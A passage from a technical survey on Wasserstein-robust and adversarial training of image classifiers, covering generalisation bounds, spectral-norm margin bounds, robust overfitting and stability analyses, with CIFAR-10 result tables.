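For a single example with a known label, the surrogate can also guarantee correct classification nearby. The previous section showed that no move of length ε or less raises the loss above φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γε²/2. If this bound is below 0.69, the model classifies the example correctly everywhere within ε. With a surrogate of 0.05 and γ = 2, this holds up to ε = 0.80. A new input has no label, so one would have to use the model's own prediction instead. The result would then show that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

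The usual certificates for classifiers that average over noise give a radius around an input within which the prediction stays constant. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to these certificates, and prefer to certify an average loss over the population because it relates directly to accuracy. Which kind is more useful depends on the application, since a bank checking one document needs a guarantee for that document, while a company choosing between two models may care more about the average.

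### Margin bounds from spectral norms

Farnia and colleagues point out that the guarantee of Sinha and colleagues does not directly cover the error rate or suggest a way to regularise the network. Their own bounds do both. The bounds use the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) and measure a network's complexity by its weight matrices instead of its number of parameters.

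The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Consider a network with D weight matrices W₁, …, W_D and h units in each hidden layer. Let S be the product of the spectral norms, and let

Λ = S(‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ + … + ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_D‖)

If the activation functions and the loss have slopes that are at most 1 and change at a rate of at most 1, then L_zz is at most Λ. Exponential linear units meet these conditions, but ReLUs do not.

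For WRM with γ > Λ, the error rate on new data under attack is, with high probability, at most the share of attacked training examples with a margin of a or less, plus a term of order

(B + S/γ) · D√(h log(Dh)) · S√R · γ/(γ − Λ) / (a√n)

and a smaller term for the confidence level. B is the largest input length. R adds up, over the layers, the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of squared weights) divided by the squared spectral norm.

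Farnia and colleagues write λ for γ, and their formula contains 1 + Λ/(λ − Λ), which simplifies to γ/(γ − Λ). The adversary increases the bound through this factor, which is close to 1 for a weak adversary and grows without limit as γ falls towards Λ. The factor comes from 1/(γ − Λ), which limits how far the perturbed example can move when the weights change.

The bounds for gradient attacks have the same form but a different factor, which is 1 + εΛ/g for a single gradient step of length ε. Here g is a lower bound on the size of the loss's input gradient at every input the attack can reach. The factor depends on g because these attacks move a fixed distance in the direction of the gradient, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse that direction where the gradient is almost zero. A WRM perturbation becomes short there, so the WRM factor does not contain g.

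The table compares the factors when ε equals the typical gradient size divided by γ, so that both adversaries move a typical example about the same distance.

| γ | WRM | One step, all gradients the same size | One step, smallest gradient 1% of typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10Λ | 1.11 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 2Λ | 2 | 1.50 | 51 |
| 1.1Λ | 11 | 1.91 | 92 |

For PGD with r steps of size α, the bound includes the sum 1 + q + … + q^(r−1), where q = 2αΛ/g. With 15 steps, this sum is just under 2 when q = 1/2 and 32,767 when q = 2. The bound also applies only to the attack that PGD finds, whereas a WRM search with γ > Λ finds the true worst case for its penalty.

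These bounds suggest keeping spectral norms small. After each update, Farnia and colleagues estimate the spectral norm of every layer and, if it exceeds a chosen limit β, scale down that layer's weights so that the norm equals β. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same type of attack as in training.

| Network and training | Train, no limit | Test, no limit | Train, with limit | Test, with limit |
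|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, PGD (Euclidean) | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| AlexNet, WRM | 100% | 61% | 76% | 65% |
| AlexNet with ELUs, WRM | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Two hidden layers with ELUs, WRM | 87% | 35% | 73% | 52% |

The limit often helped, but it made no difference for AlexNet with ELUs, even though its activations are smooth, as the theorem requires. The theorem's other condition probably failed in all the WRM experiments on CIFAR-10, which used a γ of about 0.1, or 0.2 if the penalty was the full squared distance. Λ is 5 for five layers with spectral norms of 1, so the norms would have to be well below 1 to bring Λ under γ, although the true L_zz may be smaller than Λ.

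The bounds are also too large to certify these networks. No margin can exceed √2 · S times the length of the attacked input. Even if every example reached that maximum, the spectral norms would cancel and the error term would still be at least

D√(D h log(Dh)/(2n))

before constants. For two hidden layers of 512 units and 50,000 examples, this is about 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100% whatever the weights are.

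## How generalisation bounds depend on sample size, dimension and budget

The statistical error of the certificate for a fixed γ falls like 1/√n at every transport budget. With a hard budget or a soft radius, γ can take any value, and the available bounds differ much more. Some hardly improve as the training set grows, and others cover only the loss on clean data.

### Shrinking and fixed budgets

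Someone worried only about sampling error wants a training loss that is not too optimistic. The aim is to find a radius δ for which, with high probability and for every θ,

E_P₀[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_p(P, Pₙ) ≤ δ }

The left side is the ordinary expected loss, with no attack. A larger sample represents P₀ better, so δ can shrink as n grows.

Against an attacker, δ stays fixed and both sides are worst cases:

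sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_p(P, P₀) ≤ δ } ≤ sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_p(P, Pₙ) ≤ δ } + error

In adversarial training, the error has to shrink rather than the radius δ. If δ falls to zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training and no longer protects against attacks. In the two-point example with loss z²/2, an order-2 radius of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045, raises the loss by only about 0.007.

### A ball that contains the true distribution

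The oldest approach is to make δ large enough that the ball around Pₙ contains P₀. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set their radius this way. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is then at least the expected loss under P₀, for any loss function. The argument also covers attackers, because any distribution within δ of P₀ is within δ + W_p(P₀, Pₙ) of Pₙ.

P₀ may spread over a whole region while Pₙ sits on n points, so nearly all the probability mass has to move to reach a sample point. If a million points form a regular grid in a unit cube, the spacing is 0.01 in three dimensions, 0.1 in six and 0.5 in twenty. In high dimension d, the required radius therefore shrinks only like n^(−1/d).

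For 50,000 images of dimension 3,072, this factor is 0.996, so the ball's radius is almost as large as it would be for a single image. Halving it would take about 10⁹²⁵ times as many images. Real images do not fill the space of possible pixel values, and the dimension of the region they occupy, called the intrinsic dimension, may be much lower. If the intrinsic dimension were 26, the factor would be 0.66, and halving the radius would still take 67 million times as many images.

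### Bounding the losses instead of the distribution

A ball that contains P₀ gives an upper bound on the expected loss under P₀ for every possible loss function, but training considers only the losses that one family of models can produce. For a single bounded loss, the sample average is typically within a constant over √n of the expected value in any dimension. The ball can therefore exclude P₀ as long as, for each of these losses, it contains some distribution with an expected loss at least as high as P₀'s.

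Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtained a radius of order 1/√n for linear models. In 2020, Gao's finite-sample guarantees extended this result to smooth losses with independent examples, for Wasserstein distances of order 1 and 2. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, by An and Gao, then extended it to losses with kinks, orders between 1 and 2, and examples that depend on one another, such as successive states of a Markov chain.

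An and Gao assume a transport-information inequality. For independent examples, it requires that every distribution P satisfy

W_p(P, P₀)² ≤ τ KL(P, P₀)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and τ is a constant. A distribution far from P₀ must then also differ from it greatly in its probabilities, which rules out heavy tails. If all inputs have length at most B, the inequality holds at order 1 with τ = 8B². Gaussian distributions satisfy it at order 2.

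Let N be the number of parameter vectors needed to come within 1/n of every permitted θ. For order 1, An and Gao use the radius

δₙ = √(τ(t + log N)/n)

With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the expected loss is provably at most the average training loss plus δₙ times the loss's Lipschitz constant, plus 2/n. Another theorem replaces this Lipschitz penalty with the worst-case loss over the ball, but adds an error that depends on how smooth the losses are and where they are steepest.

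Dimension still matters, but it now appears under a square root instead of in the exponent. For a linear classifier with a weight vector of length at most 1, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, log N is at most about 35,000 and √τ is about 157, which gives a δₙ of about 132. No two images are more than 55 apart, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing δₙ to 0.5 would take several billion images, which is impractical but far fewer than the older argument requires.

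### Exact guarantees

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick removed the added error terms, and Le and Malick extended their result. The extension relies on the bound described earlier, in which the average surrogates on P₀ and on the sample differ by at most γK/√n for all γ above some positive minimum. K is a constant that depends on the family of losses. An error proportional to γ has the same effect as a larger transport budget, because

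γρ + γK/√n = γ(ρ + K/√n)

Minimising over γ in the duality formula then gives

worst-case loss around P₀ at budget ρ ≤ worst-case loss around Pₙ at budget ρ + K/√n

The bound applies to the clean loss when ρ = 0 and to the loss under attack when ρ is positive. The best γ must stay above the minimum, which excludes budgets large enough for the adversary to push all the data to the highest loss.

With the half-squared cost, a budget of K/√n corresponds to a radius of order n^(−1/4), or 0.095 for K = 1 and 50,000 examples. Azizian and colleagues showed that a radius of order 1/√n is enough for smooth losses on bounded data. Birrell and Shen point out that this result needs more restrictive conditions on the loss if the radius does not shrink. Le and Malick make the weaker assumption that the loss is continuous, and their result allows general transport costs.

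### Fixed budgets and the range of γ

*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2018) was the first study of a fixed radius. It showed that, for bounded data and bounded Lipschitz losses, the trained model's worst-case loss approaches the best achievable at the rate 1/√n, where n is the sample size. But one error term contains the factor δ^(−(p−1)), where δ is the radius and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. At order 2 this factor is 1/δ, which rises from 2 at a radius of 0.5 to about 32 at a radius of 8/255.

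The factor comes from the search for the best γ. At order 2, the upper limit on the best γ grows like 1/δ, so the bound must cover a wide range of values when the radius δ is small. This result is odd, because a weaker adversary should make the problem more like ordinary learning.

An and Gao's bounds for a fixed radius do approach the ordinary bound as δ falls to zero. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random plus and minus signs on n examples, and which typically falls like 1/√n. For smooth losses and orders of at least 2, the gap between the worst-case losses on P₀ and on the sample is at most the sum of

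- the usual bound for ordinary training
- δ times a term that depends on the complexity of the gradient sizes
- a remainder of order δ², which does not shrink as n grows.

The remainder makes the bound useful only for small δ. At order 2 the middle term also contains 1/η, where η is the smallest root mean square gradient of any model in the family. A network with all its weights at zero has zero gradient, so the family has to exclude it. Robust training tends to reduce gradients, which makes this term larger.

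The factor 1/η disappears when the Wasserstein order is infinite, which is the case of pointwise adversarial training. Gao and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for this case that covers ReLU networks with bounded gradients. Their bound has an extra term that measures the complexity of the regions near the network's kinks, and it still has the remainder of order δ².

### Soft radii and reweighting

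Birrell and Shen's bound for a fixed budget has no remainder term and does not depend on the size of the budget. It covers the soft-radius costs described earlier, which follow a penalty function ψ beyond a radius ε. The loss must lie between 0 and β and be L-Lipschitz in the input, and every finite transport cost must be at most M.

Their proof deals with the unlimited range of the multiplier λ. They show that the surrogate exceeds the pointwise worst-case loss at radius ε by at most

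λψ*(L/λ), where ψ*(s) = sup over t > 0 of { st − ψ(t) }

For ψ(t) = t²/2, the surrogate differs from the pointwise loss by at most L²/(2λ). This is less than u for every λ above L²/(2u), so the pointwise loss can replace the surrogate for all these values. For smaller λ, a grid of about ML²/(4u²) values is enough. Accounting for the adversary multiplies the covering number by the size of this grid, but the bound depends on the product only through the square root of its logarithm.

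If ψ also has a linear part, the adversary never gains by leaving the radius once λ is large enough, and the grid is smaller. With a hard radius there is nothing to search for, so PGD training needs no grid.

Let Dₙ be 12/√n times the integral, from 0 to β, of the square root of the logarithm of the combined covering number. Birrell and Shen prove that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−s²n/(2β²)), the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by less than

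4Dₙ + s + the optimisation error on the training set

For β = 1 and 50,000 examples, s is about 0.011 at 95% confidence. Dₙ falls like 1/√n if the integral is finite.

A second theorem covers Birrell and Shen's hybrid adversary, which also reweights the examples. It applies only to classification, and its error also approaches zero under suitable conditions. Reweighting makes the average depend on fewer examples, which weakens the confidence terms. Each class y adds exp(−2n(p_y − p₀)²) to the probability of failure, where p_y is the probability of the class and p₀ is a number below the smallest p_y. Another term has the form

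exp(−2ns²/(βw)²)

For a Kullback-Leibler penalty on the reweighting, the theorem's condition makes w at least e^M/p₀. If there are ten equally common classes, p₀ = 0.05, ψ(t) = t²/2 and distance is the largest change to any pixel, then M is at most ½. w is then about 33, and this term alone requires an s of about 0.18 at 95% confidence. With Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 images, M is around 1,500, which makes w so large that the bound is useless.

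### Central limit theorems

The bounds so far limit an error without describing how it varies from sample to sample. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, found its limiting distribution for a penalised adversary. They let the classifier be any measurable function and define the loss as one minus the probability it gives to the correct class. Let Rₙ be the lowest penalised worst-case loss that any such classifier can achieve on the sample. They proved that

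√n(Rₙ − E[Rₙ]) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var(g(X, Y))

The function g solves the dual of the adversarial problem and gives each labelled example a value. The theorem requires g to be unique. Kim and Kwon proved uniqueness for two classes with densities on connected regions, unless the best attack merges the two classes completely. In that case, adding a constant to g on one class and subtracting it on the other gives another solution, generally with a different variance.

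This theorem describes fluctuations around the average value of Rₙ, which may differ from the value for P₀. A second theorem removes this bias by adding the same kind of random noise to the sample and to P₀, but it applies to the noisy problem instead of the original one.

The transport cost has to be strictly convex and grow faster than distance, as the half-squared Euclidean cost does. A hard radius fails this condition, and a tiny change in the data can then halve the risk. In an example from the paper, three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates, and the adversary may move each point by up to 1. It can move all three classes to the origin, where the best classifier is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third class starts at (−1.01, 0) instead, the adversary can no longer move it to the same point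 as either of the others, and the error rate drops to one third.

Kim and Kwon also bound the excess risk of the classifier learned from the sample by a constant times W₁(P₀, Pₙ), which again gives the n^(−1/d) rate. They place no restriction on the classifier, so they cannot avoid this rate by relying on the limited complexity of a model family.

### Concave certificates

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds the adversary's gain using Δ(t), the largest rise in loss that a move of length t can cause at any training example. For a Wasserstein distance of order p and a budget δ, the bound is the height at δ^p of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph of Δ against t^p. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average.

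In the two-point example, the point at 2 gives Δ(t) = 2t + t²/2, which is already concave as a function of t². At δ = 0.7906, the bound on the average loss is 3.144, while the true worst case is 2.8125. The bound is too high because it assumes the loss is as steep at the other point as it is at 2.

The method improves on a Lipschitz bound when the loss levels off. For example, a sigmoid can never rise by more than 1. Its steepest slope is ¼, so a Lipschitz bound allows it to rise by 2.5 over a distance of 10, while Chu's bound allows 0.987. The method also covers some losses with no finite Lipschitz constant, such as the square root of the prediction error.

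Chu extends the certificate to unseen data with the oldest argument, which assumes that P₀ lies within δ of the sample. Chu illustrates the benefit for large models with a network that has the dimensions of the large language model GPT-3, and a billion examples. The usual complexity bound has a term of about 365, whereas the concave bound does not depend explicitly on width or depth. But the input dimension d is 12,288, so n^(−1/d) is 0.998 and a billion examples barely reduce the radius δ.

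A related result bounds how much an adversary with a pointwise radius of ε can increase a network's Rademacher complexity. For ReLU networks, the bound is ε times the product of the weight matrices' norms. Depth does not appear explicitly in the bound but still affects it through this product, which is about a million for 20 layers with norm 2.

### Nonparametric regression

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, study how closely a ReLU network can approximate the best robust predictor when that predictor might not be a network. They assume only that the target function has smoothness α, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. They constrain the norm of the network's weights to keep its Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit κ. A larger κ lets the network approximate more functions but also allows adversarial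 perturbations to change its output more.

For a Lipschitz loss and a hard radius δ, the excess worst-case loss is at most of order

n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + δn^((d+1)/(2d+3α))

up to logarithms. The second term is δκ, with κ chosen to grow with n so that the network can approximate the target more closely. At a fixed δ this term grows without limit as data accumulate. Keeping the first rate requires δ to shrink roughly like 1/√n in high dimensions, so the result does not give convergence against an attacker of constant strength.

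With a fixed penalty γ and bounded responses, Liu and colleagues prove a bound with the same first rate but no second term. This favours the penalty, although the result concerns the excess penalised loss. It does not show that hard-budget training gets worse with more data, since the second term, which grows with the amount of data, is part of an upper bound.

Even the better rate is very slow. For α = 1 and 50,000 examples, the factor n^(−α/(2d+3α)) is 0.82 at d = 26 and 0.998 at d = 3,072. For squared error the exponent improves to −2α/(2d+5α). The rates are slow because an arbitrary function of many inputs is hard to learn even without an adversary, and the adversary makes it harder.

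The hard-budget theory also allows the adversary to change labels. If a fraction ξ of the labels in a two-class problem is wrong, the order-p distance between the clean and mislabelled distributions is at most 2ξ^(1/p). If one per cent of labels are wrong, a radius of 0.02 is therefore enough at order 1, but order 2 may require 0.2.

### Which bounds apply to trained networks

A bound that holds for every θ in a family applies even if training stops far from the minimum. The results of An and Gao, of Gao and colleagues, and of Le and Malick have this form and can cover ReLU networks. Birrell and Shen's bound on the trained model allows for optimisation error. Liu and colleagues assume exact minimisation over norm-constrained networks, and Kim and Kwon study classifiers that are not neural networks. All these results use the true worst-case loss, which gradient ascent may not find.

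Large Lipschitz constants loosen a bound most where they multiply the radius, as in Chu's layer-by-layer bound for ReLU networks and the hard-budget bound of Liu and colleagues. If the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is a million, similar to the known bounds for AlexNet, a radius of 0.5 gives an allowance of 500,000. An and Gao's error terms also contain such constants as factors.

Birrell and Shen's bound is much less sensitive. With L at a million, M = ½ and u = 0.1, the grid adds only about 30 to the logarithm of the covering number. The bound is large mainly because of the number of parameters, as with the certificate for a fixed γ. For a loss between 0 and 1, 50,000 examples and a million parameters that each add about one to the logarithm, 4Dₙ is about 215. None of these guarantees is therefore informative for a typical large image classifier, even where its assumptions hold.

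In the table, d is the input dimension and the rates leave out logarithms and constants.

| Result | Main assumptions | Budget | Rate | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball containing P₀ | Light tails | Shrinking, or added to a fixed one | Radius n^(−1/d) | Expected loss, for any loss function |
| Gao (2020) | Smooth losses, independent examples | Shrinking | Radius 1/√n | Expected loss |
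| An and Gao | Transport-information inequality, piecewise smooth losses | Shrinking | Radius 1/√n | Expected loss |
| An and Gao; Gao and colleagues | Bounded gradients, piecewise smooth losses | Small and fixed | 1/√n, plus a remainder that does not shrink | Gap between worst-case losses |
| Lee and Raginsky | Bounded data, Lipschitz losses | Fixed | 1/√n, with a factor δ^(−(p−1)) | Excess worst-case loss |
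| Azizian and colleagues | Bounded data, smooth losses | Either, with extra conditions if fixed | Radius 1/√n | Expected loss, also under shift |
| Le and Malick | Bounded data, continuous losses | Either | Transport budget 1/√n | Expected loss, also under shift |
| Birrell and Shen | Bounded Lipschitz losses, bounded finite costs | Fixed | 1/√n, whatever the budget | Excess worst-case loss |
| Kim and Kwon | Strictly convex cost, any classifier | Fixed penalty | 1/√n for fluctuations, n^(−1/d) for excess risk | Lowest penalised risk |
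| Chu | Limited growth of the loss | Must cover the distance to P₀ | Radius n^(−1/d) | Generalisation gap |
| Liu and colleagues | Lipschitz loss, norm-constrained ReLU networks | Hard radius δ | n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + δn^((d+1)/(2d+3α)) | Excess worst-case loss |
| Liu and colleagues | The same, with bounded responses | Fixed penalty | n^(−α/(2d+3α)) | Excess penalised loss |

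## Robust overfitting and whether smoothness prevents it

The bounds so far apply to any parameters a model might reach, so they cannot explain why a model gets worse as training continues. In adversarial training, accuracy under attack regularly starts to fall on the test set after a certain point while it keeps rising on the training set, which researchers call robust overfitting. One theory is that kinks in the pointwise adversarial loss cause it. If so, WRM with a large enough penalty weight γ should avoid at least part of the problem.

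### The decline in test accuracy

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD at ε = 8/255 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the training data (epochs). Test accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The table shows the same decline on other data sets, both for attacks that limit the change to each pixel and for attacks that limit the Euclidean distance.

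| Data set | Pixel limit, best | Pixel limit, final | Euclidean limit, best | Euclidean limit, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

Larger networks reached higher accuracy but still declined. Lowering the step size more gradually only smoothed the curve and reduced its peak.

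Stopping training early was the most effective simple remedy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of a smaller network that did best on them. It reached 53.1% on the test set, almost matching the best version from any point in training. When training ran to the end, penalties on the weights gave at most 47.0%, and two ways of altering the training images gave about 51%. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images labelled by another model did clearly better, at 59.8%.

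Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES had a reported accuracy of 56.6%, but Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint from plain PGD training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack.

### Uniform stability

A bound can explain a decline during training only if it depends on the training algorithm. Bounds based on uniform stability do, because uniform stability measures how much the trained model depends on any single training example. An algorithm is s-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's expected loss at any point by at most s, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices.

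The expected generalisation gap is then at most s. Suppose one model is trained on the original training set, and another on the same set with one example replaced by z′, a new example from the same source. The first model's expected loss on z′ is its expected loss on new data, while the second's is an expected training loss, because z′ is in its training set. By stability, these two expected losses differ by at most s.

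For stochastic gradient descent, one can find s by following both training runs with the same random choices. Suppose that the loss is smooth and convex in θ, its parameter gradient has length at most G, and the step size α is at most the inverse of the smoothness constant. When both runs use the same example, the step does not push their parameters further apart. With probability 1/n they use different examples, and the distance grows by at most 2αG. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2αGT/n, so

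gap ≤ 2αG²T/n

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) obtained a bound of order T^q/n for smooth non-convex losses and step sizes that shrink like c/t, where t is the step number. The exponent q is below 1 but rises with the product of c and the smoothness constant.

### The extra term for pointwise training

The argument fails for pointwise adversarial training, because a kink can push the two runs apart even when they use the same example. In the earlier linear example with x = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, suppose the runs have reached w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. The slopes there are 0.7 and −0.3, so one step of size 0.1 increases the distance between the runs from 0.002 to 0.098. On the penalised loss at γ = 2, a step of the same size reduces the distance to 0.0019.

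In their 2022 paper, Xiao and colleagues extended the stability argument to such losses. A shared step can now add up to αη to the distance, where η = 2εL_θz is the largest possible jump in the gradient. For convex losses this gives

gap ≤ 2αG²T/n + αGηT

For non-convex losses, the bound is of order T^q/n + T^q ε. The second term does not contain n, so more data does not reduce it. Strictly, this holds only once training has gone through most of the data, because the two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, but the proof adds the kink term from the first step. This qualification rarely matters, since adversarial training often lasts 100 epochs or more.

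A longer run also brings the model closer to the minimum of the training loss. With D for the initial distance to the best parameters, the excess worst-case loss in the convex case is at most

(Gη + 2G²/n)αT + D²/(αT) + G²α

The first term rises with T and the second falls, so the bound is lowest at T = D/(α√(Gη + 2G²/n)). This minimum comes sooner when ε is larger. In experiments with a fixed step size, test accuracy under attack fell faster at larger ε, consistent with this prediction.

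The timing of the overfitting fits the bound less well. The bound on the gap grows at a rate proportional to the step size, so cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 should make the gap grow ten times more slowly. Yet when Xiao and colleagues used that schedule, test accuracy began to fall at around the time of the cut. The bound does not explain why the decline began then, though the result does not contradict it, since it is only an upper bound.

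The true effect of kinks may also be much smaller than the bound. Xiao and colleagues constructed a loss for which the parameters separate by at least order ηα√T. Some extra term is therefore unavoidable in general, but √T grows far more slowly than T. Their example is a piecewise linear function, not a neural network.

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, found a similar dependence on ε and T when several computers train together without a central server. They assumed convex losses and tested the result on logistic regression. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, describes the 2022 analysis as one of the most notable theoretical contributions on robust overfitting. But *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including that robust learning can need more data and that networks are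 limited in what they can represent.

### What this implies for WRM

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues note that the extra term in ε disappears if the adversary maximises a function that is strongly concave in the input. WRM's penalised loss meets this condition when γ exceeds L_zz, so the bound of order T^q/n should apply to WRM's average surrogate without that term. This inference combines their result with the smoothness lemma of Sinha and colleagues, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

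The constants get worse as γ approaches L_zz, because the surrogate's smoothness constant contains 1/(γ − L_zz). For convex losses, the step size must shrink to match, which slows training. For non-convex losses, q moves closer to 1 unless c shrinks. In the earlier example with loss θz²/2 and γ = 3, the surrogate's curvature is 64 times as large at θ = 2.5 as at θ = 1, so keeping q the same would require steps 1/64 as large.

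The inference also assumes that the adversary finds the exact maximum. If each search ends within τ of the highest penalised loss, the two runs' gradients can differ by an extra 2L_θz√(2τ/(γ − L_zz)), which plays the same role as η. With L_θz = 1, τ = 0.01 and γ − L_zz = 2, the extra difference is at most 0.2, compared with η = 1 for a pointwise adversary at ε = 0.5.

Even with exact searches, the bound grows with T, so it doesn't rule out overfitting to a finite sample. The bound also applies to the penalised loss, so accuracy under a fixed-radius attack could still decline. An adversary with γ above L_zz may be too weak to cause much overfitting, since the extra term in the pointwise bound also shrinks with ε. A fair test would compare the two methods at perturbations of similar size.

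### Overfitting in Wasserstein-robust training

Experiments at first seem to contradict the inference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained networks with the soft-radius method of Bui and colleagues and found that they overfit much as pointwise models do. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack fell from a peak of 53.2% to 46.6% with the soft-radius method, and from 52.9% to 45.2% with pointwise training. On a larger network, accuracy fell by about 6.8 percentage points with both methods.

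These networks almost certainly did not meet the smoothness condition:

- The experiments used standard residual networks, which normally contain ReLUs, so no penalty weight is large enough.
- The transport cost was based on distance, with the largest pixel change as the measure. Within the radius it grows linearly along any straight line from the clean image, so it adds no downward curvature in that direction.
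- The algorithm adjusted the penalty weight during training, and Bui and colleagues had reported that it tended to fall to zero.

The experiments therefore show that a Wasserstein formulation alone does not prevent robust overfitting, but they don't test WRM with γ above the threshold. Farnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments don't test this either, since γ was probably too small. A direct test would be to train a network with smooth activations on data where pointwise training overfits, with γ above a proven bound on L_zz, and track its test loss at each epoch.

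### An allowance for sampling error

Liu and colleagues blame the decline on sampling error, meaning the difference between the training sample and the distribution it came from. Their remedy gives the adversary two budgets. It first moves the training distribution Pₙ to some P″ within a Wasserstein radius δ. It may then choose any P for which the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P″, P) is at most r. (They write γ for r, but it is unrelated to WRM's penalty weight.)

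The two steps correct different errors. The Wasserstein step can spread each training point over a small region, and the Kullback-Leibler step can correct the weights of regions that are over- or under-represented in the sample. Because of the order of the arguments in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, P can have weight where P″ has none. With r = 0.1, the adversary can move 9.5% of the total weight to wherever the loss is highest.

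Their theorem covers a pointwise attack of radius ε on new data. It adds a margin σ to the training radius, so that δ = ε + σ. With order p and inputs at most diam apart, let

ν = (σ/(diam + 1))^p

and let m be the number of balls of radius ν needed to cover all possible examples. Then, with probability at least

1 − e^(−rn)(4/ν)^m

the expected loss under attack is at most the worst-case training loss over the enlarged set, for every θ at once. The theorem requires neither a Lipschitz loss nor a limit on the number of parameters. But it is informative only if r is greater than m log(4/ν)/n.

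This condition is very hard to meet. For CIFAR-10 with r = 0.1, order 1, σ = 8/255, and distance measured by the largest pixel change, ν is 4/255 and log(4/ν) is about 5.5, so roughly 900 balls would have to cover every possible image. Liu and colleagues argue that the condition is more practical than it looks, because CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of only about 26. But covering a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about 10³⁹ such balls. Unless the images occupy a far smaller region than this cube, the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size.

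The training algorithm is a simplification of the theory. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Perturb the images and adjust the penalty weight as in the soft-radius method.
2. Find the weights on the perturbed examples that give the highest average loss while keeping the divergence from equal weights at most r.
3. Update θ using the weighted loss.

For example, if two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and r = 0.1, their weights become 0.29 and 0.71, and the average loss rises from 2 to 2.43. The algorithm only reweights examples in the batch and doesn't move 9.5% of the weight to the worst possible inputs, so the loss it minimises can be well below the one in the theorem.

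Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 200 epochs with three random seeds. They compared four methods, including one by Bennouna and colleagues that adds similar reweighting to pointwise training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last three columns use a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Best under attack | Final under attack | Decline (points) |
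|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 7.75 |
| Soft-radius Wasserstein | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 6.63 |
| Pointwise, reweighted | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% | 3.90 |
| Soft-radius Wasserstein, reweighted | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 3.36 |

Reweighting the Wasserstein method about halved the decline from peak to final accuracy, lowering the peak by 1.3 points and raising final accuracy by 2.0. Stopping the unweighted method at its peak of 53.2% would still have given a better model. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, final accuracy was 44.1% for the reweighted Wasserstein method, 42.8% for the unweighted version and 41.6% for pointwise training.

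Most of the reduction in overfitting on CIFAR-10 seems to come from reweighting, since reweighting also halved the decline for pointwise training. The results were weaker on CIFAR-100, where reweighting reduced the decline from 7.28 to 5.86 points for the Wasserstein method, but only from 7.50 to 7.20 for pointwise training. A larger r reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy, which was 80.4% at r = 0.2. Each epoch took about 13% longer than with the pointwise method.

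### Smoothing in the parameters

The penalty in WRM removes kinks by changing the adversary. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues kept the fixed-radius adversary and smoothed the training loss in the parameters instead. Let R(w) be the average pointwise loss of a model with parameters w. Its Moreau envelope, this time taken over the parameters, is

M(u) = min over w of { R(w) + (μ/2)‖w − u‖² }

For R(w) = |w| and μ = 1, the envelope is u²/2 for u between −1 and 1, and |u| − ½ elsewhere. The envelope has no kink at zero, but its minimum is still there. In general, M has the same global minimisers as R, so smoothing does not change which model is best.

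The pointwise loss is not convex for a neural network, but its downward curvature is limited. If the clean loss is l-smooth in the parameters w, adding (l/2)‖w‖² makes the loss at each perturbed input convex. The pointwise loss is the maximum of these losses, so the same term makes it convex too. For μ > l, the minimisation inside M therefore has a single solution, and M is smooth.

The algorithm keeps two sets of parameters, w and u, and repeats two steps:

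1. Run stochastic gradient descent on the pointwise loss plus (μ/2)‖w − u‖², updating only w.
2. Replace u with τu + (1 − τ)w, where τ is between 0 and 1.

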